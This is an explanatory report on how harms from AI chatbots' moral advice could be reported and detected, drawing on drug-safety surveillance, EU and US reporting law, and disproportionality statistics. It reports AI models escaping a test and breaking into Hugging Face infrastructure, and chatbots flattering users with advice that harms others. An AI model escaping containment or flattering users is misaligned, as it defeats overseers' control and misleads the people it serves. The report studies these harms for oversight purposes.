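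A list like this can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot gives bad advice, because a case enters only if a journalist or a member of the public thinks it worth writing about. The lawsuit over the engineer with epilepsy would qualify, but Dana's break-up would not, even if there were many others like it. The databases have an advantage over user reports because journalists sometimes find people who never knew that an AI system had affected them. For example, a newspaper investigating a benefits office may find thousands of wrongly accused claimants who could not have reported the software themselves.

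### Duties to report in the European Union

Reports from the public are voluntary, but some laws require companies to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that by July 2025 only China and the EU had such rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots.

The EU's rules depend on the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines. As DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes it, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results:

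- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which companies have criticised.

Articles 72 and 73 apply to providers, the companies or public bodies that develop a "high-risk" AI system and supply it or put it into use. Article 72 requires them to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, which is the Act's closest equivalent to drug surveillance. Article 73 requires them to report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as they establish a link with their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within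 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

High-risk systems include those for uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan. Annex III also covers software that helps decide who receives a public benefit, but not a chatbot that gives advice about a boyfriend.

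In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the rules for these systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which kept its original date. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the general starting date did not change, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026.

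However, the postponed Section 1 contains the rule that makes a system high-risk. Until that rule applies, no system on the Annex III list legally counts as high-risk, so Articles 72 and 73 seem to be in force without yet binding the providers of those systems. The amending regulation does not say this explicitly, and a court could disagree. Section 3 will also require users of a high-risk system, such as a benefits office, to tell its provider about serious incidents, but only from December 2027.

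A system already on the market when the rules begin will fall under them only if its design changes significantly. If the system is for public authorities, however, its provider and users have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A benefits office could therefore use its existing software for several more years before anyone had to report a serious incident.

Guidance is also incomplete. In September 2025, the European Commission published *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which describes incident reports as an early warning system and a way to hold providers accountable. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on the draft, but the Commission does not appear to have published a final version. Separate guidance on the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires is due by 2 September 2027.

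Article 55 is more relevant to chatbots, and it already applies. It covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Filing a report is not an admission of fault. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

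A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets more precise deadlines. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* mentions five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The first well-known cases have involved security. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, describe how OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, and warn that the Act may not require reports of similar incidents in future. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards.

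### Duties to report in the United States

The United States has no general federal law requiring companies to report harms from AI, although rules for particular products, such as medical devices, can apply to the AI inside them. Two states require more reporting than federal law does.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries or deaths that result from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. It does not cover harm from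 bad personal advice, including deaths.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on the same day. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and describe their procedures. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users were in crisis or if the chatbot had become better at noticing them. It also will not show what else the chatbot said.

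New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

### Bad advice that breaks no law

None of these duties would cover what happened to Dana and Marc. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health, no law on fundamental rights was broken, and neither of them lost property in the sense the AI Act probably intends. Harms at levels 1 and 2 of the severity scale would almost never qualify, and many at level 3 would not either. For example, a man who loses contact with a child he helped to raise suffers a lasting harm that is not on the EU's list.

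Article 55 could apply to the scale's level 4 example, the woman whose partner nearly kills her, because the chatbot's advice may have led indirectly to serious harm to her health. But the developer would have to learn of the attack and accept that the advice contributed to it. It would probably hear of the attack only if she, her family or a lawyer linked it to the chatbot's advice.

| Duty | A lawful but unfair ranking | Advice that ends a relationship | Advice that contributes to a serious injury |
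| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Monitoring may detect it once the rules apply, but no report is due unless serious harm follows | No | No, because personal advice is not on the high-risk list |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No | No | Possibly |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No | Hardly ever |
| SB 243 | No | No | Only as part of a yearly count, if the chatbot referred the user to a crisis service |

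A benefits office's software might give higher fraud scores to people who return their forms late, many of whom are late because they are caring for a sick relative. If the law allows this, the provider has no breach of rights to report, even if most people would think the scores unfair.

OpenAI would probably not have had to report the GPT-4o update either. The update came before Article 55 began to apply in August 2025, but even today OpenAI would have to report it only if the model's advice had led to serious harm, for example if someone had stopped taking medication and become gravely ill. TNW describes the same gap in the code of practice, where no deadline clearly applies if a model behaves in a way nobody intended but causes no concrete harm.

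Lawmakers could close part of this gap without defining good advice. Balendran and colleagues note that regulators and manufacturers recall more than 1,300 drugs a year on average, and that for the FDA a recall includes correcting a product as well as removing it. A similar rule could require a developer to publish a report whenever it withdraws a model version, or changes a system prompt, because of how its chatbot was treating or advising people. The developer's decision would trigger the duty, so no official would have to rule on when someone should leave a partner. OpenAI's voluntary post of 2 May 2025 is roughly what such a report would look like. But developers would have a reason to describe corrections as routine updates, so a regulator would need the power to see their internal records.

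## Why reporting systems miss most harm

Most harms from medicines never appear in a reporting system, even though doctors know these systems exist and the law requires drug companies to use them. People are likely to report an even smaller share of the harms from AI moral judgments.

The number of reports about a product depends on three other numbers:

reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports

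Regulators want to know how often using the product leads to harm, but a reporting system gives them only the number of reports. That number may double because the product has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because a newspaper has written about it.

### How many harms go unreported

To measure under-reporting, researchers search intensively for drug reactions in one place, such as a hospital, and then check how many reached the official system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Doctors were not reliably better at reporting serious reactions. In five studies of general practice, a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions, but in five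 hospital studies the median was 95% even for serious reactions.

Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away, is hard to overlook. Yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes. But staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. Local habits may affect reporting as much as the severity of the reaction does.

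More recent estimates vary widely. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) divided the number of reports about each drug by the drug's estimated use and compared the result with the known rate of each side effect. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the FDA had received reports of between 0.01% and 44% of events, depending on the drug and the event. For some other drugs the figure was over 100%, presumably because the expected number was too low or people had reported events that the drug did not cause.

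Researchers can also estimate how many cases everyone has missed by comparing two incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ cases, and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The capture-recapture method assumes that if the first list contains, say, half of the cases on the second list, it also contains half of all cases. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* (2022), a French study of kidney injuries caused by drugs, found that the researchers' own group of patients included 75% of the identified cases, while the national reporting database included only 6.1%.

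A chatbot developer could try the same method. Suppose users report 200 cases of harmful advice about relationships, and interviews with a random sample of users find 100 such cases, four of which had also been reported. The estimated total is 200 × 100 / 4 = 5,000. Because only four cases are on both lists, the true number could be anywhere from about 2,000 to 18,000. And since both lists come from users, neither would include a case that only someone like Marc could describe.

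### Reports without a denominator

Dividing reports by the number of users doesn't solve the problem if people report different products at different rates. McAdams, Staffa and Dal Pan (2008), in *Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA*, studied severe muscle breakdown in people taking statins. They estimated the number of hospital cases for each drug by multiplying the rate found in a population study by the drug's national use, then compared the estimates with the FDA's reports. The FDA had received reports of about 5% of the estimated cases for atorvastatin, 14% for simvastatin and 31% for cerivastatin. Two equally dangerous statins could therefore have appeared to differ sixfold in risk, even to someone who knew exactly how many people took each one.

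Changes in the number of reports over time are just as ambiguous. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?* (2015), reports to the FDA of serious drug reactions grew four times faster than outpatient prescriptions between 1998 and 2005. This may be because medicines became more dangerous or because doctors became more willing to report.

For moral judgments, it is unclear even what counts as a use. A developer knows how many conversations its chatbot has, but the relevant number for Dana's case is how many concern a quarrel with a partner. Uses are even harder to count for an agent. The café manager's agent may have taken a hundred steps to fill Sunday's shifts, only one of which involved deciding whose reason for a day off mattered more.

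### Publicity and novelty

Doctors received a warning letter about cerivastatin while it was still on sale. McAdams and colleagues estimate that the share of muscle injury cases reported to the FDA rose from 14.8% to 35.0% after the letter. That increase would multiply the number of reports by about 2.4 even if the drug was no more dangerous than before.

Most warnings seem to have much less effect. *Stimulated reporting* (Hoffman et al., 2014) compared reporting on 100 drugs after real FDA alerts with reporting after sham alerts, which served as a control. Reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. The two findings are compatible if a typical alert attracts much less attention than an occasional scandal does.

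A drug's newness may affect reporting less than people once thought. In the Weber effect, reports about a drug rise for about two years after launch and then fall, as doctors lose interest in its known side effects. Hoffman and colleagues found little sign of this pattern in 62 drugs approved from 2006 to 2010 (reported in Reactions Weekly, *Little evidence of Weber effect in US FAERS*, 2014). However, they counted total reports rather than reports per use, so growing sales could have hidden a fall in the rate.

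Chatbots attract publicity more easily than most medicines, as the complaints about the GPT-4o update showed. If a newspaper ran a story about chatbots breaking up couples, Dana might remember her own case and report it in November, eight months after the conversation. She might also get the date wrong. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way for de-risking preclinical off-targets* (2017) sorted FDA reports by the date of the event and found spikes on the first day of each month and larger ones on the first day of each year. People who have forgotten a date probably enter the first of the month. A wrong date seldom matters for a drug, but it could lead a reviewer to the wrong version of a chatbot.

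### Rofecoxib and harms that are common anyway

Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller used mainly for arthritis. American and European regulators approved it in 1999. More than 80 million people took it before the manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Many of these people were old enough to have a heart attack anyway. Suppose a doctor has 100 elderly patients on the drug, and one of them would normally have a heart attack each year. If the drug doubles the risk, the doctor should expect two. But even if the drug were harmless, about a quarter of such doctors would see two or more by chance, so a doctor who sees two has little reason to suspect the drug. Among a million such patients, there would be 20,000 heart attacks instead of 10,000, a difference too large to be chance, but no single doctor sees enough patients to notice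 it.

The first clear evidence came from a trial called VIGOR, whose results reached the FDA in June 2000. About 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Because the trial had no placebo group, it couldn't show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The prevailing explanation at first was that naproxen was preventing them. A warning about heart attacks and strokes was added to rofecoxib's label in April 2002. A second trial, APPROVe, later compared rofecoxib with a placebo and found a higher risk after 18 months of treatment. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in the same month as that finding.

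Health records might have revealed the danger sooner, without a trial. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) retrospectively analysed the health records of about 30 million Europeans. By the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were 4.5 times as frequent while people were taking rofecoxib as when they were not. The ratio later settled at around two. In the World Health Organization's database of reports, the signal did not appear until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn.

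That database eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking rofecoxib. About 93% of the heart attacks had happened before the drug's withdrawal, but people reported them only after the danger became public. Patadia and colleagues suspect that some doctors then felt confident enough to report, and that lawyers may have encouraged others.

The comparison probably understates the value of the reports. The researchers searched for "acute myocardial infarction" and two rarer terms, but not for plain "myocardial infarction", so they may have missed earlier reports. Their analysis of the health records did not adjust for other differences between people who did and did not take the drug, and obtaining the data would in practice have taken another six to twelve months.

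Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) support the main finding in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, which draws on the records of British general practitioners. They first compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. Current use was associated with an 18% higher risk, which would have been detectable three years after launch. They then compared each patient's rofecoxib use in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier three-month periods. Patients had been taking the drug in 42% of the periods just before the event, but in only 29% of the earlier ones. This comparison gave an 83% higher risk, which would have been detectable after two years. The 83% figure may be too high because rofecoxib was becoming more popular,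 so patients were more likely to be taking it in later periods anyway.

*The Tell-Tale Heart* (2007) reports that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on sale, and that the rise tracked prescriptions for it and a similar drug. Stays for appendicitis and pneumonia did not follow the same pattern.

Break-ups and family quarrels are also common when no product is involved. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 people who complain to a chatbot about a partner would leave within six months anyway, and the chatbot's advice raises the number to 55. Nobody could identify the extra five, because they would all have their own reasons for leaving, as Dana did. Researchers studying rofecoxib could find prescriptions and heart attacks in the same health records. No comparable records link conversations to break-ups, and an unmarried couple's separation may not be officially recorded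 at all.

### What the US device database shows

Medical devices that use AI already have a compulsory reporting system, whose record gives some idea of what a similar system for moral judgments might collect. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023.

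Two product codes, the FDA's labels for device types, account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One, with 319 reports, covers a machine that identifies microbes in patients' samples. The other, with 275, covers a blood sugar monitor that people use with a phone app. Four codes account for 82% of the reports. These devices may have more reports because they have more users or because their makers are more conscientious about reporting, rather than because they are the worst. The database does not record how often people use each device, so it cannot be used to determine the reason.

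Many reports also lack the details an investigator would need.

| Detail | Reports that lack it, out of 943 |
| --- | --- |
| Where the event happened | 943 (100%) |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 610 (65%) |
| When the event happened | 298 (32%) |
| The reporter's occupation | 283 (30%) |

Location matters because an AI device's performance can vary between hospitals. Reports about devices in general have fewer gaps, but about 22% lack the date and about 13% lack the reporter's occupation. Manufacturers cannot always fill the gaps. The maker of the blood sugar monitor wrote in one report that it had tried several times to reach the user without a reply.

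The categories are unreliable as well. Of the 943 reports, 857 describe malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Both deaths involved users of the blood sugar monitor, and nobody attributed either one to the device. A spouse phoned to report one death, which later proved unrelated. The other user had many health problems, and nothing linked the death to the monitor. These were adverse events, but the FDA's rules reserve the "death" category for cases where the reporter thinks the device may have been responsible.

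One reported "injury" involved a patient whose heart scan had wrongly come back clear, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. Some of the blood sugar "malfunctions" were user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A remote heart monitoring system had only two reports, which would put it near the bottom of a ranking by report count, but both described failures to send emergency alerts.

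Babic and colleagues also write that if emergency doctors find a triage tool useless, they will ignore it and nobody will tell the manufacturer. Similarly, a caseworker might learn to disregard a bad fraud score without reporting it, and staff at another office who still trusted the scores would never hear about the problem.

### Why moral harms are harder to report

A patient with a rash can see the harm, knows what medicine he took, and has a doctor who can connect the two. People harmed by an AI system's moral judgments usually lack at least one of these.

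| | A patient with a rash | Dana | Marc | A benefits claimant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the harm obvious? | Yes | Perhaps not, if she is glad she left | Yes | Yes, the payments have stopped |
| Does the person know that a product was involved? | Yes | Yes | No | Often not |
| Is there a reason to suspect it? | The rash began after a new medicine | Only if she realises what the chatbot failed to ask | No | Only if other claimants compare notes |
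| Who could help with a report? | A doctor or pharmacist | A counsellor, if she has one | Nobody | A lawyer or advice charity |

Dana liked the advice, as people in the sycophancy experiments liked the flattering replies, so she may never report it. She also may not notice how much it swayed her. Advice that pleases the user but harms someone else is hard to catch through users' complaints.

Marc's problem is worse, because he cannot report a conversation he doesn't know about. A shorter form or a bigger button in the app would not help him.

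Some harms are invisible in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that reports an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. The device is clearly faulty, but no single patient's result proves it, because someone with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Similarly, no single case can show that a chatbot finds abuse at different rates for men and women, or that a system sends too many single parents to fraud investigators.

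Finally, most people who ask a chatbot for advice do so alone. With medicines, a doctor, pharmacist or nurse may notice harm even if the patient does not. These professionals still fail to report most of it, and a 2009 review found that their knowledge and attitudes had a lot to do with this. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated that review. Hospitals can train nurses to report harm, but no one could extend that training to everyone who might ask a chatbot for relationship advice.

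Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) expect indirect harms from AI to go largely unreported, even in medicine. Their paper, *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, sets out a plan to review reports from three countries and gives familiar reasons for gaps in reports about devices: people do not connect the harm with the device, do not know how to report it, or work in places where nobody reports such harms. Most harms from moral advice are also indirect, since they happen only after a person acts on it.

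### Ways to get more reports

Lawmakers can make reporting compulsory, but a company can report only what it knows. The device database shows how little information compulsory reports can contain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is mandatory, as with vaccine reactions, and *Why are there deadly drugs?* mentions documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported. Still, developers probably receive far more complaints about their chatbots than any outsider does, so a duty to hand these over would be useful even if it uncovered nothing new.

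Developers could also ask users directly. Dai and colleagues suggest a report button beside each answer or a request in a later message. Experience with medicines suggests that easier reporting changes the kind of reports received as well as the number. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* (2026) notes that reports to the European database grew after a 2012 change in EU law, mainly because members of the public reported more non-serious reactions. For moral advice, though, almost all reports would have to come from the public.

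If asked on the night of the quarrel, Dana would probably have said that the chatbot had helped. A message three months later could ask what happened next and whether she still agreed with the advice. It should not mention the subject on a locked screen, where a violent partner might see it. Nobody knows how many more harms such a message would reveal, but a developer could find out by sending it to a randomly chosen half of its users.

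Aviation protects people who report safety problems. NASA collects confidential reports on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and some aviation schemes also offer limited immunity from penalties. The California report suggests that reporting works better when reporters have such protection or when everyone involved has an interest in removing the danger, but it doesn't estimate how many more reports protection produces. Pilots have an obvious interest in safe aircraft, but a flattered user and a developer who wants satisfied customers have much less reason to report flattery.

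Protecting people who report problems would help most inside organisations. A caseworker might notice that the fraud software keeps flagging people who care for a sick relative, but say nothing for fear of annoying the manager who bought it. A developer's staff may be in a similar position when an update seems wrong to them but the test results look good. Dana has no employer to fear, but she would want to know who could read her report.

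Third parties could report some of what users miss. Marriage counsellors, legal advice centres and charities for abused partners see many people with similar troubles, and they could ask each one whether a chatbot or an official's software played a part. A charity that hears from 30 claimants in a month can notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. But it would still see only people who seek help, and it might have strong views about when couples should separate.

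Affected people can also pool their own records. Dai and colleagues describe FairFare, a system that collects pay data from drivers for ride-hailing apps. Each driver may suspect that the app underpays, but only the combined figures can show it. Drivers used the figures to organise, and the project led to changes in the law. Benefits claimants could do something similar if the office told them that software had scored their claims. A law requiring this disclosure might improve reporting more than any change to the form, because people cannot complain about a system they don't know exists. Such a law would be harder to apply to Marc, since telling him about the conversation would betray Dana's confidence.

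Babic and colleagues propose relying less on individual cases. Manufacturers would send the FDA an update every three months if they had changed a device's training data or the conditions in which people use it. They would also check whether the device treats similar patients alike. A chatbot's developer could include results from tests that present the same quarrel with the sexes swapped. Such updates would reveal some patterns that no single report can show, although the company would still be checking its own product.

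### What reports can still find

Under-reporting is a serious obstacle to counting harms but a much smaller one to discovering them. Suppose 100 people suffer a strange new harm and each has a 6% chance of reporting it. There is about a 94% chance that at least three of them will report it, and three similar reports are enough to make a reviewer look. Some evidence also suggests that doctors are better at reporting reactions they have not been warned about. A British government answer in Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, cites an estimate that general practitioners reported 30 to 50% of serious reactions that were not yet on a drug's label.

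Reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, unlike tests or searches of records. Users also know things about their own work, families and communities that a developer's testers don't. Even casual posts can reveal a change in how people use a product. Dai and colleagues mention an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, in which posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o was released in May 2024. Anyone following the forum could have noticed this almost as it happened, although the posts could not show how common such use was or what had caused the increase.

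A chatbot might begin telling jealous husbands to test their wives' loyalty by pretending they have lost their own jobs. Hardly any tester would think to write a question about that. But a wife who found the conversation on a shared tablet could report it, and the developer would then know what to search for.

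## Finding a signal in pooled reports and tracing its cause

A developer that receives thousands of reports has to decide which ones point to a fault in a particular model version. Drug regulators face the same task with medicines. They first look for disproportionality, meaning that one kind of report is more frequent for one product than for the others in the same database, and then they investigate the cause. A developer can use the same calculations, and it can investigate the cause in ways no doctor can.

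### Comparing one version with the others

Suppose a developer has 7,000 reports about its chatbot, 1,000 of them about version B. Reviewers have marked every report of one process fault, in which the chatbot gives a confident verdict on someone who was absent, like the one on Marc.

| | Confident verdict on an absent person | Any other complaint | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version B | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
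| Other versions | c = 60 | d = 5,940 | 6,000 |
| Total | 90 | 6,910 | N = 7,000 |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe the most common measures. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of such reports for one product by the share for all the others:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (30 / 1,000) / (60 / 6,000) = 3.0

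Verdicts on absent people make up 3% of the reports about version B and 1% of the rest. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (30 / 970) / (60 / 5,940) ≈ 3.1

The two ratios are close because these reports are a small part of each total. The information component (IC) compares the actual count with E, the count we would expect if version B had the same mix of complaints as the whole database:

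E = (a + b)(a + c) / N = 1,000 × 90 / 7,000 ≈ 12.9

IC = log₂(a / E) = log₂(30 / 12.9) ≈ 1.2

An IC of 0 means the count is what we would expect, and each extra point means a doubling of the ratio of observed to expected reports. Very small counts can give misleadingly high values. For example, a single report where we would expect 0.1 gives an IC of 3.3. Some researchers therefore add 0.5 to both counts, as in *Incretin-Based Drugs for Obesity*. That lowers the IC for the single report to 1.3 but leaves version B's at about 1.2.

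The chi-squared statistic measures whether the difference could easily be chance:

χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] ≈ 27

If version B were no different from the others, a value of 4 or more would occur less than 5% of the time. Yates's correction, a common refinement, lowers version B's figure to 25.5, which is still far above 4.

The usual rule for a signal is a PRR of at least 2, a chi-squared of at least 4 and at least three reports, which version B easily meets. For the ROR, analysts usually require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 1, and version B's interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.8. For the IC, the lower end must be above 0.

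The PRR is calculated from numbers of reports, not numbers of users or conversations, so a PRR of 3 does not mean that version B is three times as likely to judge an absent person. If version B produced twice as many faults of every kind, every number in its row would double and the PRR would stay at 3. If the developer instead fixed a billing error that had caused 500 of version B's complaints, the 30 reports would become 6% of its total and the PRR would rise to 6, although the advice had not changed.

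The next step is to read the 30 reports, as drug reviewers do, and check whether the developer already knew about the fault. Cutroneo and colleagues add that the absence of a signal is not evidence of safety.

### Publicity and masking

Now suppose a newspaper reports that version B breaks up couples. More people recognise their own experience and report it, and the 30 reports become 60, although the model is the same as before. The PRR becomes

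(60 / 1,030) / (60 / 6,000) ≈ 5.8

If the story had been about chatbots in general and had doubled this kind of report for every version, the PRR would have been about 2.9, almost the same as before. Publicity therefore distorts the ratio most when it names one version, as a warning letter about cerivastatin named one statin. The developer can check for this effect by calculating the PRR for each week and seeing whether it rose before or after the story. It should also sort reports by the date of the conversation, since many late reports will describe older conversations.

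Publicity about another version can hide a signal, an effect called masking. Suppose the newspaper names version A, one of the older versions, and 200 more version A users report a verdict on an absent person. The versions other than B now have 260 such reports out of 6,200, or 4.2%. Version B still has 3%, so its PRR falls to 0.7 and it looks better than average. Leaving out the 200 extra reports brings the PRR back to 3.0.

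Reports about COVID-19 vaccines masked signals for other drugs on a large scale. Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*, found that these vaccines accounted for 49.2% of the reports that the World Health Organization's database received in 2021. In that database and those of the United States and Japan, they counted 221 drugs with a headache signal when the vaccine reports were included and 387 when they were excluded. People reported headaches after vaccination so often that the reports raised the background rate against which every other drug was measured.

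A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could have the same effect on a shared database. If most of its users' reports concerned flattery, a small company's chatbot would have to flatter people far more than average before anyone noticed.

### Choosing what to compare with

The PRR depends on what the comparison group contains. A version used in a relationship-advice app will attract more complaints about verdicts on partners than one used for spreadsheets, even if the two behave identically. Drug surveillance has the same problem. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes how SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs, seemed to cause kidney injury. The signal disappeared when researchers chose a more suitable comparison drug, and later studies suggested that SGLT2 inhibitors may even protect the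 kidneys.

Narrowing the comparison can also hide a real fault. A cancer drug that damages the heart may look normal beside other cancer drugs, because many of them do the same. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the full database and using narrower groups as a check. *Myocarditis and Pericarditis Post-mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination* raises a similar concern about two vaccines of the same type, since reports about one can mask a signal for the other. Versions of a chatbot usually share most of their training, so comparing them would not reveal a fault they have in common. An outside body that pooled reports from several companies would have a better chance of finding it.

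Changes over time also make versions of an AI system hard to compare. A developer may replace every version of its chatbot within months, whereas a drug like aspirin stays the same from year to year. Reports about the old versions then come from an earlier period, with different users and different news. Staff at the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network that searches health records, ran into this problem when they tested their methods on two whooping cough vaccines. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the older vaccine appeared to carry a lower risk of seizures than the newer one, although earlier studies had led staff to expect the opposite. Recorded seizures had risen strongly over time, probably because data collection had improved.

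Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, measured the error in such comparisons. They tested whether a flu vaccine appeared to cause 93 conditions that it almost certainly does not cause, such as a bruised toe. Comparing vaccinated people with patients from the previous year gave erratic results that tended to make the vaccine look harmful. Comparing the weeks after vaccination with other weeks for the same people gave almost no error.

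A developer could keep an older version running for a small random group of users and compare reports on the two versions from the same weeks. It could also track complaints that a change in moral advice cannot affect, such as those about subscription charges. If these tripled after an update along with complaints about moral advice, the cause would probably be a new report button or a different mix of users.

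### Checking many pairs at once

A developer with 20 versions and 50 kinds of complaint has 1,000 pairs to check. If each pair has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the developer will get about 25 false alarms even when nothing is wrong. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the test for each pair would need a false-alarm rate of 0.005%. Such a strict test would usually miss a fault with only a few reports, so a better approach is to use a looser threshold and have people read what it flags.

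Some false signals reach the public. Hammad and colleagues describe early analyses that found more reports than expected of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking statins. An FDA investigation and later studies found no increase in risk. A false alarm about a chatbot might do less damage than one that frightens people into stopping their medicine, but it could lead a developer to change advice that was sound.

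### Looking at the data every week

Checking the reports often can reveal a harmful update sooner, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If an analyst applies an ordinary 5% significance test to a growing set of reports 50 times, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third.

Sequential tests limit false alarms from repeated looks at the data by setting a higher threshold that covers all the looks. The mathematician Abraham Wald published the original version in 1945, but it required the analyst to specify in advance the increase in risk to detect. A wrong guess could delay or prevent an alarm. The maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, avoids the guess by using whichever increase best fits the data. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review by Pfizer researchers (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), describes how MaxSPRT became a standard tool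 for monitoring vaccine safety.

At each look, the analyst compares O, the number of events so far, with E, the number expected if the product is harmless. If O is no higher than E, the score is 0. Otherwise it is

score = O × ln(O / E) − (O − E)

Schuemie and colleagues set the threshold by simulation. A computer simulates, say, a million surveillance periods in which the product is harmless and records the highest score in each. The threshold is the score that only 5% of these periods exceed. In this example, a developer expects three reports a week of a verdict on an absent person, and the simulations give a threshold of 3.5.

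| Week | Expected so far | Reported so far | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 9 | 17 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 12 | 23 | 4.0 |

The alarm comes in week 4. An ordinary 5% test would have raised it in week 3, so adjusting for weekly testing delays the alarm by one week here. Silva and Kulldorff conclude in *Continuous versus group sequential analysis* that analysts should test whenever new data arrive instead of deliberately waiting for more.

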